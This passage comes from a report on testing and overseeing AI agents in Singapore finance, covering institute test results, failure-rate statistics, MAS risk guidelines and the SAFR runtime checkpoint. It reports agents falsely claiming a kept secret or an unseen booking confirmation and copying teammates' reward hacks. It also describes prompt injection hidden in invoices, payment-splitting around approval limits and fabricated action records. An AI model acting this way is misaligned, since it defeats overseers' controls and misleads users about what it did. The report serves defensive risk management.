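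Some of the failures would be easy to overlook. A refund agent worked out that it must not reveal the internal risk flags on a customer's account. It then listed the flags in its reply to the customer and later reported that it had kept them private. Another agent clicked the "Pay" button for flights and claimed to see a confirmation that had never appeared. It added the flights to a calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete. If the supplier agent did this, the ledger would show an invoice as settled when the bank had paid nothing. Testers therefore need the log of what the tools did, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

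The table also shows how much a score can depend on the test environment. On the Singapore-designed scenarios, model B met every criterion in 58% of runs in one environment and 35% in the other, even though the two institutes had worked together to align the environments. The gap was larger in the January round, when the best model scored 39% in Singapore and 8% in Korea. A bank should be wary of relying on a vendor's test results, since the vendor will have used different tools, data and instructions from the bank's.

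### How much can a clean result prove?

A small error rate can become a large one over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent of one another. The chance that it completes a 20-step task without error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in about 18% of 20-step tasks. To complete 99% of those tasks without error, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

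The supplier agent takes ten steps on each of 2,000 invoices a day. If each step were 99% accurate and errors were independent, about 190 of those invoices would involve at least one error. In practice, errors are rarely independent, so the true number could be higher or lower. One smudged invoice might cause several mistakes, so the same number of mistakes would affect fewer invoices. An agent might also notice and correct a mistake. This rough estimate still shows why a bank shouldn't infer the reliability of whole runs from good results on single steps.

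A different calculation applies when an agent passes every test. Suppose the bank runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. But it can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean almost 100 failures a day if the agent takes 10,000 actions a day.

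The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions would get through 300 trials without a failure about 74% of the time. The bank would see ten failures a day from such an agent in live use.

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate after n clean trials is about 3 divided by n. To be confident of no more than one failure in 10,000 actions, the bank would need about 30,000 clean trials. With very few trials, the shortcut is less accurate and the uncertainty is very large. Model B met every criterion in all ten runs of one staff-onboarding scenario in Singapore's environment, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Ten runs can help researchers compare models, but they can't show that an agent is ready to handle payments.

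### What the test environment leaves out

Both calculations depend on the trials resembling the agent's real work, but live conditions are hard to copy. Suppliers redesign their invoices, a connected system slows down at the end of the month, and staff reply to the agent in ways no tester thought of. Korea's institute connected its agents to a real Slack workspace because it could not easily build a copy of the service. A bank can't do the same with its payment system without risking real money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reported in 2026 that agents also tend to treat obviously artificial scenarios as simulations, which makes it hard to predict from such tests how the agents will behave in real use.

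Changes to the agent can also make old results misleading. If the model's supplier replaces it with a new version, the bank's 300 clean trials are evidence about a model the bank no longer uses. A new tool or a rewritten instruction may have a similar effect.

Attackers cause a different problem, since they don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose only one kind of planted instruction in 1,000 works on the supplier agent. A random sample of 300 would probably miss it. But an attacker who found it could put it in every invoice and might then succeed nearly 100% of the time.

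Test attacks may also be too weak. In the network's third exercise, agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command. They passed, but the result gave little reason to think they would resist a better attack. Seah and colleagues concluded that testers needed more realistic attacks.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what happens when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Harvard Business School researcher Sumer Vaid studied whether agents learn from one another to reward hack, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models.

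The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automated tests was faulty. Correct code would fail it, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

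When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating substantially, but when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, most agents still cheated after one warning.

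The results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid notes that models may rank differently in other settings, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to finance. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also didn't always last, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

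Still, a bank could create similar conditions without meaning to. Suppose several payment agents share a log, and one gets a S$15,000 invoice past a S$10,000 approval threshold by splitting it into two payments. The other agents would see in the log that the method works. Testing a single agent with an empty log would not reveal whether it would copy the method. IMDA advises firms to test agents both individually and together, and Vaid's results suggest that the joint tests should include an agent that has already broken a rule.

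### Why test at all?

A bank can use tests to compare products on the same work. On the Singapore-designed scenarios, model B met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs in Singapore's environment, while models A and C did so in 31 and 33. In Korea's environment, the figures were 59 of 60 for B, 34 of 60 for A and 28 of 59 for C. The two institutes disagreed about how often the agents did the whole job properly, but both found that B handled data most safely by a wide margin. The institutes don't name the models, so a bank choosing between the three would have to run the comparison itself.

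Testing also reveals faults before they hurt anyone. The refund agent disclosed a fictional customer's risk flags, and a language model played the traveller with the unconfirmed flight. In live use, a bank might learn about the same faults from a complaint or a missing payment, after the agent had repeated them many times.

Firms can start testing fairly cheaply. Project Moonshot is free to use, and IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation don't charge for guidance or introductions in the sandbox. The testing company may charge, but IMDA and the foundation have been working towards paying part of the fee. Firms can keep their results confidential, which makes it easier for nervous firms to take part but means other firms learn less.

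The computing needn't take long either. In Baek and colleagues' tests, runs took between about half a minute and 13 minutes on average, depending on the scenario and model. At five minutes each, 300 runs would take 25 hours on one machine, and a bank could divide them among several. Staff time is likely to cost more than computing, because people must write the criteria and check the judge model's work. The institutes checked a tenth of their runs by hand, which for 300 runs would mean reviewing 30.

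Testing for rare failures is much more expensive. The 30,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take 2,500 hours of computing, and someone would have to review 3,000 runs. The bank might have to repeat the tests after a model update. For rare but costly failures, the bank may do better to spend the money on a runtime checkpoint, an automatic check between an agent's decision and its execution.

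Even a small test can show where such controls should go. After the refund agent's mistake, a company could give the agent only a note to refer the case to a supervisor, instead of the customer's risk flags. The agent could still handle the request but would have no flags to disclose.

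## What must Singapore's financial firms do under the MAS guidelines?

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They expressly include AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank can ignore IMDA's framework, but the MAS guidelines are supervisory expectations, so MAS will weigh any departure from them when it assesses the bank.

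The expectations fall due in two stages. The table combines the dates in Tan's report with Digital Policy Alert's description of each stage:

| Section | Subject | When firms should meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight by the board and senior management | From 7 October 2027 |
| 4 | Systems, policies and procedures for managing AI risk | From 7 October 2027 |
| 5 | Controls across the AI life cycle | By 7 October 2028 |
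| 6 | Capability and capacity | By 7 October 2028 |

### From principles to expectations

MAS began in 2018 with 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), according to Linklaters. One principle holds decisions made with AI to at least the same ethical standards as decisions made by people. Another makes firms accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build. Customers should also be able to request a review of decisions that affect them.

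Even a bank that agrees with all this may not know how to check whether its credit model treats people fairly. In 2019 MAS started Veritas, a project in which financial and technology companies developed methods and open-source software for such checks. The first methods covered fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing.

In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. That December it published an information paper describing good practices it found, such as keeping an inventory of AI and rating each use by its risk. The banks mostly used generative AI to assist staff, so the review provided little information about software that acts on its own.

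MAS drew on that review for the draft guidelines it published on 13 November 2025, which turned practices at some large banks into expectations for every financial institution. The draft covered the same four subjects as the final version, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

### What the industry said

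The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group for banks, asset managers and other firms, strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability (ASIFMA, 2026). The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers, also sent comments. According to Tan, MAS later reported "strong support" from respondents for guidelines based on principles and proportionate to risk.

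Because the guidelines set out principles and let firms choose their own controls, a bank can't be sure MAS will find its controls adequate. Detailed rules would remove that doubt, but rules written for the agents of 2025 might already be out of date. Before the final version appeared, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defended the approach as a way to let firms manage risk proportionately while AI evolves (Fintech News Singapore).

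The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, but the final version allows 24 months for the sections on life cycle controls and capability. These sections require the most technical work, so the extra year gives firms time to hire staff and build systems.

### A loan agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to review small business loan applications. The agent reads each application, collects bank statements and a credit report, asks for anything missing, and checks whether the applicant meets the bank's lending policy.

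For loans up to S$20,000, the agent can approve the application, send the offer and release the money. It can't reject anyone, and refers any application it doesn't approve to a credit officer, who decides. It handles 400 of these applications a month and approves 250, with an average loan of S$12,000.

The steps below follow the draft where it is more specific than MAS's October announcement, although MAS may have changed some of the wording since.

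### What does the board decide?

The board and senior management should oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. According to Tan, this includes setting the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take) and approving its policies and procedures.

The board wouldn't normally read the loan agent's instructions, but it should know how much money the agent can lend. Even with a limit of S$20,000 per loan, 250 loans a month averaging S$12,000 each add up to S$3 million a month, or S$36 million a year, without a person approving any of them. The board might therefore set a monthly total of S$4 million. Engineers could enforce this limit in the lending system, so that a sudden flood of approvals couldn't exceed it.

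Senior managers also need to name someone who answers for the agent. The head of small business lending is probably a better choice than the head of technology, because she already answers for bad loans and can tell when a decision looks strange. She would need help from the fraud team with forged bank statements and from the security team with planted instructions. The draft suggested a committee drawn from several departments for firms whose overall exposure to AI risk is material.

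### The inventory

Under the draft, a firm should identify where it uses AI and keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory. Agents are harder to track than credit scoring models, which specialist teams build and rarely change. An employee may be able to assemble an agent in an afternoon with ordinary office software, and a supplier may add one to a product the firm already uses.

The inventory also needs to describe what each agent can do. If the loan agent's entry read only "language model, used in lending", a risk manager could mistake the agent for a tool that summarises applications. A useful entry would record the agent's purpose, its owner, the model and version, the data it reads, the tools it can use and its S$20,000 limit. If someone discovered a serious flaw in the model, the bank could look up every agent that relied on it and suspend those that can move money.

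The bank could refuse to issue credentials to any agent that isn't in the inventory. An unregistered agent might still exist, but it couldn't reach the lending system. This would build on IMDA's advice to keep all agents' identities and permissions in one place. Asking departments to report their agents once a quarter instead would leave gaps.

### The materiality assessment

The firm then rates how much harm an AI use could do. This rating, called a materiality assessment, determines how strict the firm's controls should be. The draft named three dimensions for the assessment. Impact is the effect on the firm, its customers and others if the AI goes wrong. Complexity covers how hard the technology is to understand and how new the application is. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI, including how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people are involved.

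Reliance matters most for agents, because a bank can change it without changing the model. Here is how the bank might rate three versions of its loan agent:

| What the agent does | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects documents and summarises them | Moderate: it handles confidential records | High | Low: an officer reads the file and decides |
| Recommends a decision | Moderate to high: it may sway the officer | High | Moderate: an officer can overrule it |
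| Approves loans and releases the money | High: S$3 million a month | High | High: nobody reviews an approval first |

All three versions could use the same model from the same supplier, so the bank learns very little from the supplier's description of its product as "low risk".

A rating can also become wrong even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the bank starts with the second version, but its officers gradually stop reading the files. The bank then relies on the agent almost as much as it would under the third version, so it should raise the rating.

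The firm rates its own AI, and a lower rating means less work. A lending department under pressure to launch might persuade itself that S$12,000 loans are too small to matter. Someone outside the department should therefore check the rating, considering the agent's total lending as well as the size of each loan.

The rating also allows a small firm to do less. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) says the draft sets baseline policies for every firm and adds further duties for firms with AI built into their operations. A fund manager with ten staff who use a chatbot to summarise research might need little more than a policy on confidential information and regular checks of the summaries. If it let an agent place trades, it would need much more, despite its small staff.

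### Controls before launch

The draft's life cycle controls range from the data a firm uses to how it handles later changes, and include fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, security and monitoring. All of these are familiar from older credit models, but agents complicate several of them.

#### Data and testing

The bank could start by running the agent on 1,000 old applications. Its records show which loans were repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the agent approves someone an officer rejected, the bank can't tell from the records whether the agent or the officer was right.

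The bank could therefore also run the agent in parallel with its officers. For three months, the agent would process live applications without sending offers or money, and officers would decide the same cases without seeing its results. If the agent and officers disagreed on 60 of the resulting 1,200 comparisons, a senior officer could read all of those cases and look for a pattern. The parallel run would still miss problems that emerge slowly, because a small business may take a year or more to default.

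#### Fairness

A conventional credit model produces scores that a bank can compare across groups of applicants, and the Veritas methods suit this well. An agent also chooses how to deal with each applicant before any credit decision. It might ask some applicants for two documents and others for six, or reply more slowly to people who write in imperfect English.

The loan agent can't reject anyone, but an applicant who gives up after the sixth request never reaches a credit officer. The bank might miss this if it compared approval rates only among completed applications. To check, it could create 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the owner's name or writing style, then compare the number of requests and the time taken, as well as the decisions.

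#### Explanations

A credit officer should be able to tell an applicant why the bank turned her down. The agent can write a fluent explanation, but it may not give the actual reason for the agent's recommendation. For example, an agent that referred an application because it misread a bank statement might report that the business was too new.

The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent collect the documents and extract the figures, while a conventional scorecard with fixed weights determines whether the applicant qualifies. The explanation would then come from the scorecard, and an officer could check each figure against the original document. The bank would lose some flexibility, since a scorecard can't account for an unusual but promising business, but such cases would go to an officer, who would have to judge them anyway.

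#### Human oversight

Officers review the 150 applications a month that the agent doesn't approve. This protects applicants from wrongful rejection but doesn't catch wrongful approvals, which cost the bank money and may leave a business with a debt it can't repay. Officers should also read a random sample of the approvals. Reading 25 a month would cover a tenth of them.

### Controls after launch

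The bank won't learn for months whether the agent's loans were good, so it needs earlier signs of trouble. One is the approval rate, which is normally 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. Some variation is due to chance. If applications are independent of one another and their quality doesn't change, the standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) is:

√(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024

In about 95% of months, the rate should fall between roughly 58% and 67%, which is within two standard errors of its usual level. If it jumped to 72%, the bank should find out why. The cause might be harmless, such as a marketing campaign that attracted stronger applicants, or it might be a new version of the model that applies the lending policy less strictly.

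But this measure would miss a careful fraudster. Suppose ten applications a month contained forged bank statements, and the agent approved them when it should have referred them. The approval rate would rise to 65%, well within its normal range, and the bank would lose up to S$120,000 a month. To catch such fraud, the bank needs checks on individual loans, such as obtaining statements directly from the applicant's bank or blocking several loans to the same account. A runtime checkpoint could apply these checks before the bank pays out the loan.

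Change management is also harder than with a conventional model. A bank might rebuild its credit scorecard every few years and formally review it each time. The loan agent could change several times a month, and if it keeps a memory of past cases, its behaviour could change without anyone deciding to change it.

The bank needs to decide in advance which changes call for new tests. It could keep a fixed set of several hundred applications and rerun them after every change, and repeat the parallel run only for a new model or a higher lending limit. It should also keep the previous version ready to restore. When the bank retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials, since an attacker could still use them.

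### AI from other companies

Few banks train their own language models, so most agents will depend on outside suppliers. Firms remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This continues the FEAT principle on bought models. If the loan agent approves bad loans because its model's supplier made a mistake, MAS will still hold the bank accountable.

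The word "operate" matters when the bank outsources work. Suppose it pays another company to verify applicants' documents, and that company replaces some of its staff with an agent. The bank may not know about the agent, but it remains accountable for the result. It would need a contract that requires the company to disclose its use of AI and give notice of major changes.

A bank can't inspect most suppliers' training data, and a supplier may refuse to explain how its model works. The bank can still test the finished agent on its own loan applications, limit what the agent may do and arrange a substitute. For the loan agent, the simplest substitute is to have credit officers take over, provided there are enough of them. If the bank had cut its lending team from ten people to two after the launch, a week-long outage would leave a long queue of applications.

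One bank's precautions don't solve the problem of several banks relying on the same model. If a faulty update made that model approve loans too easily, they might all begin making bad loans in the same week. Each bank could see only its own losses, so MAS would be better placed to notice the pattern, especially if it collected and compared firms' AI inventories.

### Staff and systems

The last section covers whether a firm has the people and technology for the AI it uses. For the loan agent, the bank needs someone who can design tests and read the logs, a security specialist who understands prompt injection, and credit officers who can recognise a bad recommendation. It also needs systems that can store the logs and run the tests.

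Large banks can hire or train these people. A small lender that buys a finished agent might have nobody who can judge the seller's claims. It could pay an accredited tester, but it would still need an employee who understands the results well enough to act on them. If it can't find one, it should probably give the agent a less risky job, such as collecting documents.

Firms have until October 2028 to meet the capability requirement, a year after the inventory and materiality assessment are due. They will need some of that capability sooner, because a lender that doesn't understand prompt injection can't sensibly assess the materiality of an agent that reads documents from unknown senders.

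### Handbooks for putting this into practice

MAS has tried to help firms through Project MindForge, a collaboration with the industry on AI risk. On 20 March 2026 it published the project's toolkit, which 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other partners helped develop. The toolkit contains a detailed handbook and a set of case studies. The handbook covers governance, risk assessment, life cycle controls and the skills and systems a firm needs ("enablers"), according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). A shorter handbook for executives accompanies it.

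The toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and "emerging agentic AI technologies", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). The main benefit for a bank with an agent is a worked method for the inventory, the rating and the controls, which it can adapt instead of inventing its own. But the toolkit came out while MAS was still considering comments on the draft guidelines, so a firm should check it against the final guidelines.

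Four days later, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI (Rajah & Tann Asia). Guardrails are automatic filters on what a model receives or produces. In the loan agent, one filter might look for instructions hidden in an applicant's documents, and another might stop a message that contains someone else's account details.

Such filters are useful for agents but were first developed for systems that produce text. A filter that looks for offensive or confidential content would pass a correctly formatted, politely worded loan approval even if the applicant had forged every document. The bank would still need limits on the action itself, which SAFR, the industry white paper of July 2026, addresses.

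According to MLex, MAS also planned a workgroup under its BuildFin.ai industry initiative to help firms adopt the toolkit and to address risks from newer technologies such as agents. The workgroup could give firms more specific advice on agents before MAS issues any further guidance.

### Does the timetable suit agents?

The order of the two stages makes sense because a firm can't match its controls to the risk until it knows what AI it uses and how much harm each use could do. A short deadline might also encourage small firms to copy a consultant's policy and never apply it. Because the guidelines set out principles, they shouldn't need rewriting each time a new model appears.

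However, an agent can do a lot in two years. If the bank launches its loan agent in January 2027, the agent will have approved about 5,250 loans worth S$63 million by the time MAS expects the full life cycle controls 21 months later. DBS planned to let its assistant for individual customers block cards from the last quarter of 2026, about two years before that date. In June 2026 the FSB warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times.

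Guidance written specifically for agents will probably take even longer. The current guidelines took almost 11 months from consultation to final version, and firms then have at least a year before the first expectations apply. If MAS opened a consultation on agents in January 2027 and followed the same timetable, its guidance would appear around the end of that year and start to apply in late 2028, or in 2029 if the consultation opened later. IMDA revised its agent framework after four months, but a voluntary document is easier to revise.

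In the meantime, existing rules on lending, technology risk and outsourcing still apply to agents, and MAS can ask a bank about its agents at any time. MAS can also respond faster to urgent threats. In July 2026 it formed a taskforce with the banking association to deal with cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models, as Tan reported.

The delay probably matters least at the largest banks, which had some of these practices in place by 2024. It matters more at a small payment company or lender that buys a ready-made agent and has never managed a complicated model. Such a firm could follow the timetable exactly and still run its riskiest agent for more than a year with weak tests and little monitoring.

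A firm can avoid this by choosing which systems to apply the controls to first. The deadline for the life cycle controls is October 2028, so the bank can apply all of them to the loan agent before launch and to its document summariser later. MAS could encourage this by asking firms, from October 2027, which of their agents can move money or make commitments to customers, and what controls those agents already have.

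## How would a runtime checkpoint stop an agent's payment?

A runtime checkpoint could stop an agent's wrong payment before the money leaves, even if the agent has passed every test its bank sets. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper dated 3 July 2026, describes how a firm could build such a checkpoint.

MAS developed SAFR with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The companies worked through BuildFin.ai, a MAS initiative in which financial institutions, technology providers and research institutes develop AI tools together.

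*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists three gaps that the drafters saw in existing controls. Risk teams check a model before release and auditors check the records afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment the agent acts. When an agent needs a person's decision, the request tends to arrive as an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Each institution has also built its own guardrails, which don't work with those of other institutions.

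### The four components

SAFR depends on a record called the governance envelope. For each action, the envelope states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. It also lists the steps the agent took, such as the tools it called and data it retrieved. Four components then use the envelope.

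The system first checks the agent's identity by matching it against a register of agents that the firm recognises. This only works if the firm can tell its agents apart, and Boksic points out that a register doesn't help if an agent and a human developer look identical in the logs. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identity codes for companies, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" as a possible solution. An agent could use these to prove cryptographically who it is, which organisation it belongs to and what authority it has.

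The controls repository holds the firm's rules in a form that software can apply. The rules come from company policy, regulation, product terms and users' mandates, which set the actions, amounts and counterparties an agent may handle. Checks against generic rules, such as a spending limit, give a definite yes or no, while checks against AI-specific rules, such as a requirement that the agent's evidence be good enough, often give only a probability.

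The disposition engine compares the proposed action with the rules that apply and picks one of four outcomes:

- Auto-execute: the action goes ahead.
- Observe: the action goes ahead, but the engine flags it for monitoring.
- Escalate: the action waits until a person decides.
- Deny: the action doesn't go ahead.

A firm tunes the engine using five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake would affect customers, how sensitive the matter is to regulators, and how unusual the action looks. Judging whether an action is unusual requires a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent won't have.

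The audit log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each stage took. The system can add entries but not change old ones, and any tampering should leave a trace. The log must be independent of anyone with a stake in how events are later viewed, so the agent can't maintain it.

### Following four payments

Suppose a bank's treasury agent pays the bank's larger bills. Its mandate allows payments of up to S$50,000 each, in Singapore dollars, to suppliers on an approved list. The figures are illustrative, and SAFR would allow the bank to choose different rules.

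The agent first wants to pay S$18,400 to an approved cleaning company:

1. The agent submits an envelope. It proposes to pay S$18,400 to the company because an invoice matches a purchase order, and it attaches both documents.
2. The checkpoint finds the agent in the register and confirms that its credential is valid. If the security team had suspended the agent overnight, the process would end here.
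3. The controls repository supplies the relevant rules: the S$50,000 limit, the approved list, a ban on paying the same invoice twice, and a requirement for a matching purchase order.
4. The disposition engine finds that the payment meets all of them and chooses to auto-execute.
5. The audit log records the decision, and the checkpoint releases the payment.

All this might take less than a second, and no employee sees it. Here is how the bank could handle three other payments:

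| Proposed payment | What the checkpoint finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S$72,000 to an approved software supplier | The amount is above the limit | Escalate |
| S$9,600 to a company that isn't on the list | The agent has no authority to pay this company | Deny |
| S$31,000 to an approved caterer that usually bills S$12,000 | The payment is within the mandate but unusual | Observe |

A treasury manager receives the envelope for the S$72,000 payment and decides whether to approve the payment. She needs a deadline, and the payment should fail if she misses it, in line with IMDA's advice to reject by default. Her approval should cover only the payment she saw. If the agent could change the account number afterwards, it could use her approval to pay someone else, so any change must send the payment back to step 1.

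The S$9,600 payment is the smallest of the four, and the only one the engine denies. The bank could have escalated it instead, but a manager with a long queue might approve a small bill from an unfamiliar company without checking it. After a denial, the purchasing team has to check that the company is real and add it to the list, and then the agent tries again. The agent must not be able to edit the list.

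The caterer's bill may be for a large event, or someone may have typed the wrong figure. "Observe" is risky here because the money goes out before anyone looks, so a cautious bank would escalate the bill instead. "Observe" would better suit a transfer between two of the bank's own accounts, since staff could easily move the money back.

### Can the agent go around it?

If the agent can reach the payment system by another route, the checkpoint works only when the agent follows instructions to use it. The bank therefore has to take away the agent's own payment credentials and set up the payment system to accept the agent's transfers only from the checkpoint.

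A firm can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, developers build the agent to produce an envelope before each action. With a gateway, the firm leaves the agent unchanged and intercepts its requests to other systems. A gateway probably suits agents that a bank buys from a supplier and can't rewrite. But an ordinary payment request contains an amount and an account number, not the agent's reasons, so the gateway may have less evidence to check.

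### Four ways to get a bad payment through

#### Splitting the payment

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for S$120,000. A single payment of that size would go to the treasury manager for approval, but the agent instead proposes three payments of S$40,000, each within the mandate. A checkpoint that looked at each payment separately would approve all three.

The bank can also limit the total paid, for example to S$100,000 per supplier in any seven days. The first two payments would still go out, and the third would go to the manager. A rule that escalates any second payment against the same invoice would involve the manager sooner, after S$40,000 had gone out rather than S$80,000.

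The checkpoint also has to update its totals as fast as the agent submits payments. If the agent submits all three payments at once, the checkpoint might compare each one with a total of zero. To prevent that, the checkpoint should add each payment to the total as soon as it approves it, without waiting for the money to leave.

Even then, an approved supplier could stay under the limit and still collect S$2.34 million in a year by sending one false bill for S$45,000 each week.

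#### A prompt injection that stays inside the mandate

Suppose a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in its invoice for the agent to treat the bill as matched to purchase order 8812. The payment satisfies both rules because the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is below S$50,000.

The bank also requires a matching order, but it relies on the envelope's own statement that there is one. SAFR acknowledges this problem. Boksic says a sophisticated injection could lead an agent to make up a consistent record of its steps, and he recommends comparing the envelope with a separate record of what the agent did. His employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound. In the tests that Singapore and South Korea ran, one agent reported a flight confirmation that had never appeared.

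A separate record might show only that the agent opened order 8812, not that the order matched the invoice. The checkpoint should therefore fetch the order itself and compare its amount with the invoice's. The payment would still pass if the supplier had a genuine order but never did the work, as it might if a clerk were checking, so someone has to confirm that the work was done.

The mandate still helps in this case. The money can only go to an account on the approved list, so a stranger who plants text in an invoice gains nothing. The bank also knows who received the money and can try to recover it.

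#### A badly written rule

Suppose the programmer who wrote the spending limit compared the amount with 50,000 without checking the currency, and also left out the rule that payments must be in Singapore dollars. The checkpoint would then let the agent pay US$50,000, which is worth more than the limit of S$50,000. It would allow every such payment, and the log would record each one as compliant.

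A human reviewer might have noticed the dollar sign. Without one, the bank should test its rules as carefully as it tests the agent. It could try payments of S$49,999, S$50,000 and S$50,001, then the same numbers in other currencies. It could also run each new rule on last month's payments before switching it on, and require a second person to approve the change. If a mistake still gets through, the bank can at least use the log to find every payment the faulty rule affected.

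Rules can also be too strict. If the checkpoint rejected a payment to "Tan Catering Pte. Ltd." because the approved list omitted the full stops, suppliers would complain and staff would want to loosen the rule quickly, but a rule rewritten in a hurry is more likely to have mistakes.

#### Several agents acting together

If five of the bank's agents each have a S$50,000 limit, they could together pay one supplier S$250,000 in a few seconds. The bank can prevent this by sending all five agents' payments through the same checkpoint and counting them towards one shared limit.

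Risky combinations of permissions are harder to spot. One agent might have permission to add suppliers to the approved list and another to pay them. Each acts within its mandate, but together they can pay anyone. Banks have long separated these duties among employees, and they need to do the same for agents. A checkpoint enforces this separation only if someone has written a rule for it.

Some problems involve agents at many firms. Suppose 300 companies use agents to manage their cash, and a worrying news report about one bank leads all the agents to withdraw their companies' deposits within the same ten minutes. Each company's checkpoint could correctly approve its own transfer, yet the bank might run short of cash, and nobody could tell why from a single company's log. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the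 Australian government, identifies selected risks from agents interacting across organisations and who can act on each one. SAFR aims to make different firms' safeguards work together, which could make their records easier to compare, but a central bank would still have to collect those records.

### How many reviewers would a bank need?

Suppose a large bank's agents propose 20,000 actions a day, the checkpoint escalates 5% of them, and each review takes three minutes:

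20,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

That would take a little over six full-time staff working eight-hour days without breaks, so the bank would probably need seven or eight, which a large bank can afford.

The average doesn't show busy periods. If a third of the day's escalations arrived in one hour at the end of the month, they would create almost 17 hours of work. Seven reviewers would need about two and a half hours to clear it, and some payments might miss that day's deadline.

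Most of the payments the reviewers see will also be fine. If 20 of the 20,000 actions are wrong and the checkpoint escalates all 20, the reviewers will approve 49 payments for every one they should stop, which makes automation bias a serious risk.

The bank could cut the review load to ten hours a day by escalating only 1% of actions. If it did so by raising the spending limit, it would miss errors in the payments it no longer reviewed. It would be better to improve the automatic checks so that the checkpoint, rather than a person, fetches the purchase order and confirms that it matches the payment. The rules could then send fewer good payments to reviewers and still catch the bad ones.

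Automatic checks cost money too, especially if they use another language model to judge the evidence. According to an opinion article carried by Singapore Law Watch, AI companies sell their models for well below what they cost to run, so both an agent's work and the checks on it look cheaper than they are. This matters little for spending limits and approved lists, which cost almost nothing to check.

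### What have firms used SAFR for?

Firms have applied SAFR in three areas, according to the MAS announcement reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026):

- In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates.
- In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments, which is meant to make compliance reviews faster and more consistent.
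- In client engagement, agents produce insights about clients and draft material for staff within approved limits on content.

Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. HSBC and JPMorganChase also helped develop SAFR but aren't on that list.

Only the first area closely resembles the treasury example. In the other two, the agent mainly produces text, which a checkpoint can't test against a numerical limit such as S$50,000. The checkpoint would need a language model or a person to decide whether a draft letter to a client contains unsuitable investment advice. Mistakes are more likely in these two areas, but they are also easier to correct if an employee reads the letter before it goes out.

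MAS's announcement contains no measured results, and neither do the law firm and trade press summaries of the white paper. MAS mentioned efficiency gains but didn't report the number of payments, the share of actions escalated or the number of errors stopped. The examples are therefore evidence that several large firms found the design workable enough to try, but they don't show how often it stops a bad payment or delays a good one.

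### Could a white paper become an expectation?

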